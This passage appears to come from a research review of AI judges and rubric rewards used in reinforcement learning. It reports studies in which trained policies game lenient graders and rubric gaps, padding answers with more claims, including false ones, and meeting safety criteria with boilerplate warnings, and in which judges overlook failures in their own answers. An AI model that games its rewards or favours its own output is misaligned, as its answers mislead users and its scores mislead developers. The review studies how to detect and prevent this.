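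This improves on rewarding verdicts alone, but stated reasons may still be rationalisations. The method also treats the annotators' reasons as complete. If they preferred answer A to the retailer's question because it was thorough, a judge that identified the problem with the spending figure would receive no reward for doing so.

### Broad and deep evaluation

*Beyond Length Scaling* compares two ways for a judge to reason. In a broad evaluation, the judge considers many qualities, such as clarity, tone and accuracy. In a deep one, it first works out its own answer, then uses it to check a few important points. The researchers trained some judges on broad evaluations, some on deep ones, and others on a mixture that used broad evaluations for questions of preference and deep ones for questions of correctness. They then trained all the judges further with a reward for correct verdicts. The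 table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Preference: examples only | Preference: after verdict rewards | Correctness: examples only | Correctness: after verdict rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 68.2 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Broad | 69.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Deep | 65.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 78.7 |

The paper concludes that breadth helps with preference and depth helps with correctness. The correctness results support this throughout, but for preference, breadth had an advantage only before the verdict rewards. After them, the two kinds of judge were equally accurate.

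The mixed judge learned to choose its evaluation method by type of question. It chose the expected method 73% of the time at first and 95% after training with verdict rewards. Open-ended advice has no answer key, and the judge would probably treat it as a question of preference, which could be a problem. A judge that evaluated the retailer's two answers broadly might credit A for costs, targets and customer research, while one that first tried to solve the problem might notice that the spending figure proves little. The paper acknowledges that tasks such as long research reports need both kinds of evaluation, but it includes no tests in which a deeper answer competed with a more comprehensive one.

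### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubrics offer another way to control what a judge rewards. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic method. Ideally an expert writes a list of criteria for each prompt. To save money, they had a language model write the criteria from a reference answer, with 7.5 per prompt on average. Each criterion falls into one of four categories: essential, important, optional or pitfall. In training, GPT-4o-mini reads the policy's answer and decides which criteria it meets. One version of the reward is

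reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In another version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The rubric's two essential criteria are using the formula and recommending about 150. Its three important criteria are explaining the partial dose, showing the steps and using the patient's data. It also has one optional criterion and one pitfall. The weights add up to 5.3.

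Suppose one answer recommends a dose of 150, explains why and avoids the pitfall, but shows no calculation. It earns 2.6/5.3, or 49%. Another shows the calculation and uses the patient's data, but recommends giving all 780 at once. A strict grader gives it 1.7/5.3, or 32%, because it meets only half of two criteria. The criterion about steps also requires the answer to mention the lower dose, and the optional criterion also requires it to say that severe acidosis calls for caution. A grader that gives full credit for half-met criteria would add 1.0, raising the dangerous answer to 51%, ahead of the safer one.

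Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics worked better than asking a judge for a plain score. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, a policy trained on plain scores reached 23.9%. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer raised this to 32.0%, and those written with one raised it to 35.9%, about the same as human-written rubrics (34.8%). Using one list of generic criteria for every prompt worked less well than writing a rubric for each. GPT-4o-mini graded both training and evaluation, so some of the gain could come from the judge's quirks. Those quirks can't explain the improvement on a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, where scores rose by up to 7% in relative terms.

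Judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to pass it if the judge had written the answer. On coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook its own failures as those of unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge on those tests (97%), so this ratio compares two small error rates.

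On HealthBench, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 clearly favoured its own answers, but several other judges scored their own answers more harshly than other models'. A majority vote among judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The bias affected criteria about communication more than criteria about accuracy, which is worrying for anyone who wants to grade something as subjective as insight.

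### Exploiting the grader and exploiting the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a grader misapplying a good criterion and a rubric leaving something out. They trained a small policy on medical and science questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the grading.

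Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They credited a two-part criterion when the answer met only half of it, read unstated claims into an answer, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

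These mistakes can give shallow answers credit meant for deeper ones. For example, a criterion might ask for the observation that keen customers install the app, but a lenient grader might credit any remark about customer loyalty.

Using a stronger grader didn't make up for the rubrics' flaws. After the policy was trained in medicine with the strong grader, three judge models using the rubrics preferred it to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

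The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain. The policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* highlights the safety criteria, which made up 8.4% of the weight and which a policy can often meet with a standard warning to see a doctor. No people compared the answers, so the judgement that the trained policy did worse also comes from language models. But such judges often favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here is fairly convincing.

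Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. The policy writes answers when given the rubric, and the researchers calculate how probable those answers would be without it. When this probability stops rising, the policy has probably stopped learning to meet the criteria. The measure correlated closely with the panel's rubric scores (0.91 to 0.97), but it can't detect gaps in the rubric itself.

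Several newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, which should make it harder to exploit any one criterion but can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, which could catch problems that nobody foresaw. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies when exploitation begins by building known biases into a judge and monitoring whether the policy discovers them.

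### Can anyone write insight into a rubric?

Someone who already has the insight can add it to the rubric, such as the point about keen customers in the retailer example. The policy never sees the rubric, so it would have to find the point itself to earn the credit. With enough prompts like this, it might learn to look for such problems in general. Rubrics written from reference answers do better than those written without them, which is indirect evidence that this kind of expert knowledge helps.

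The weights would need care, because several optional criteria can together outweigh an essential one. Suppose the rubric makes this criterion essential, with a weight of 1.0, and adds four optional criteria with weights of 0.3 each: mentioning costs, setting targets, comparing other channels and asking customers. Answer A meets only the four optional criteria and earns 1.2/2.2, or 55%. Answer B meets only the essential one and earns 45%. The developer could prevent this by giving credit for the optional criteria only when an answer meets the essential one.

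Gunjal and colleagues found that removing pitfall criteria from their rubrics made no difference to the result, although such criteria could discourage a policy from listing every objection it can think of. They suggest that useful pitfall criteria are hard to write because the writer has to anticipate how the policy will go wrong.

A general criterion such as "offers a non-obvious insight" would allow credit for points the rubric's author missed, but the grader would have to recognise them without much help from the rubric. A more promising compromise might be to ask whether the answer identifies an assumption the user's conclusion depends on and correctly explains what follows if the assumption is false. None of these experiments tested such a criterion.

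### What human readers confirmed

Most of the reported improvements in trained policies were measured by language models. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge to match human reasons, and the resulting policy scored 69.1% on a creative-writing benchmark graded by a language model, compared with 62.0% when the judge was trained on verdicts alone. The policy trained with the mixed judge from *Beyond Length Scaling* improved from 45.0% to 46.4% on maths tests with known answers, but a model also graded its larger gains in following instructions. Language models also graded the research ideas from a policy trained on citation signals.

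Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, used human judgments to train and test a reward model for stories. Professional screenwriters had chosen the better story in each of more than 4,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each pair, and the researchers kept about 1,400 analyses whose verdict matched the screenwriter's whichever story came first. They trained a generative reward model on these analyses, then rewarded it for correct verdicts on the remaining pairs and on other pairs where several language models agreed. On 500 new pairs, it matched the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a scalar reward model of the same size.

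The researchers used this judge to train a 72-billion-parameter policy that continues a story from an outline and character descriptions. People then compared its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | Preferred the trained policy (%) | Tie (%) | Preferred the other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same policy before reinforcement learning | 72.4 | 10.1 | 17.5 |
| A policy trained with the scalar reward model | 66.8 | 12.3 | 20.9 |
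| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |

These differences are too large to be chance, but the policy trained with the scalar reward model also lacked an adjustment that gives some examples more weight in training. When Li and colleagues used the adjustment with both reward models, readers still preferred the stories from the policy trained with the generative one 62.7% of the time. So human readers saw the improvement as well as the judge, which the other training experiments with reasoning judges or rubrics did not establish.

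It is unclear whether the stories became more original, because the researchers collected separate ratings for creativity but don't report them. The outline already supplied the main events, and the published prompt for labelling extra pairs lists consistency, character, logic and pacing among its general criteria, but not originality. The paper also doesn't describe the readers or report whether they knew which model had written each story. The scalar reward model's accuracy was close to chance, so the comparison mainly shows that a fairly accurate judge trains a better storyteller than a very inaccurate one.

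A blind comparison is close to the right test for a story, because pleasing attentive readers is much of what a developer wants. It is less reliable for advice or philosophy, where people can prefer the trained policy's work even when it is no better, as Wen and colleagues found with questions and programs.
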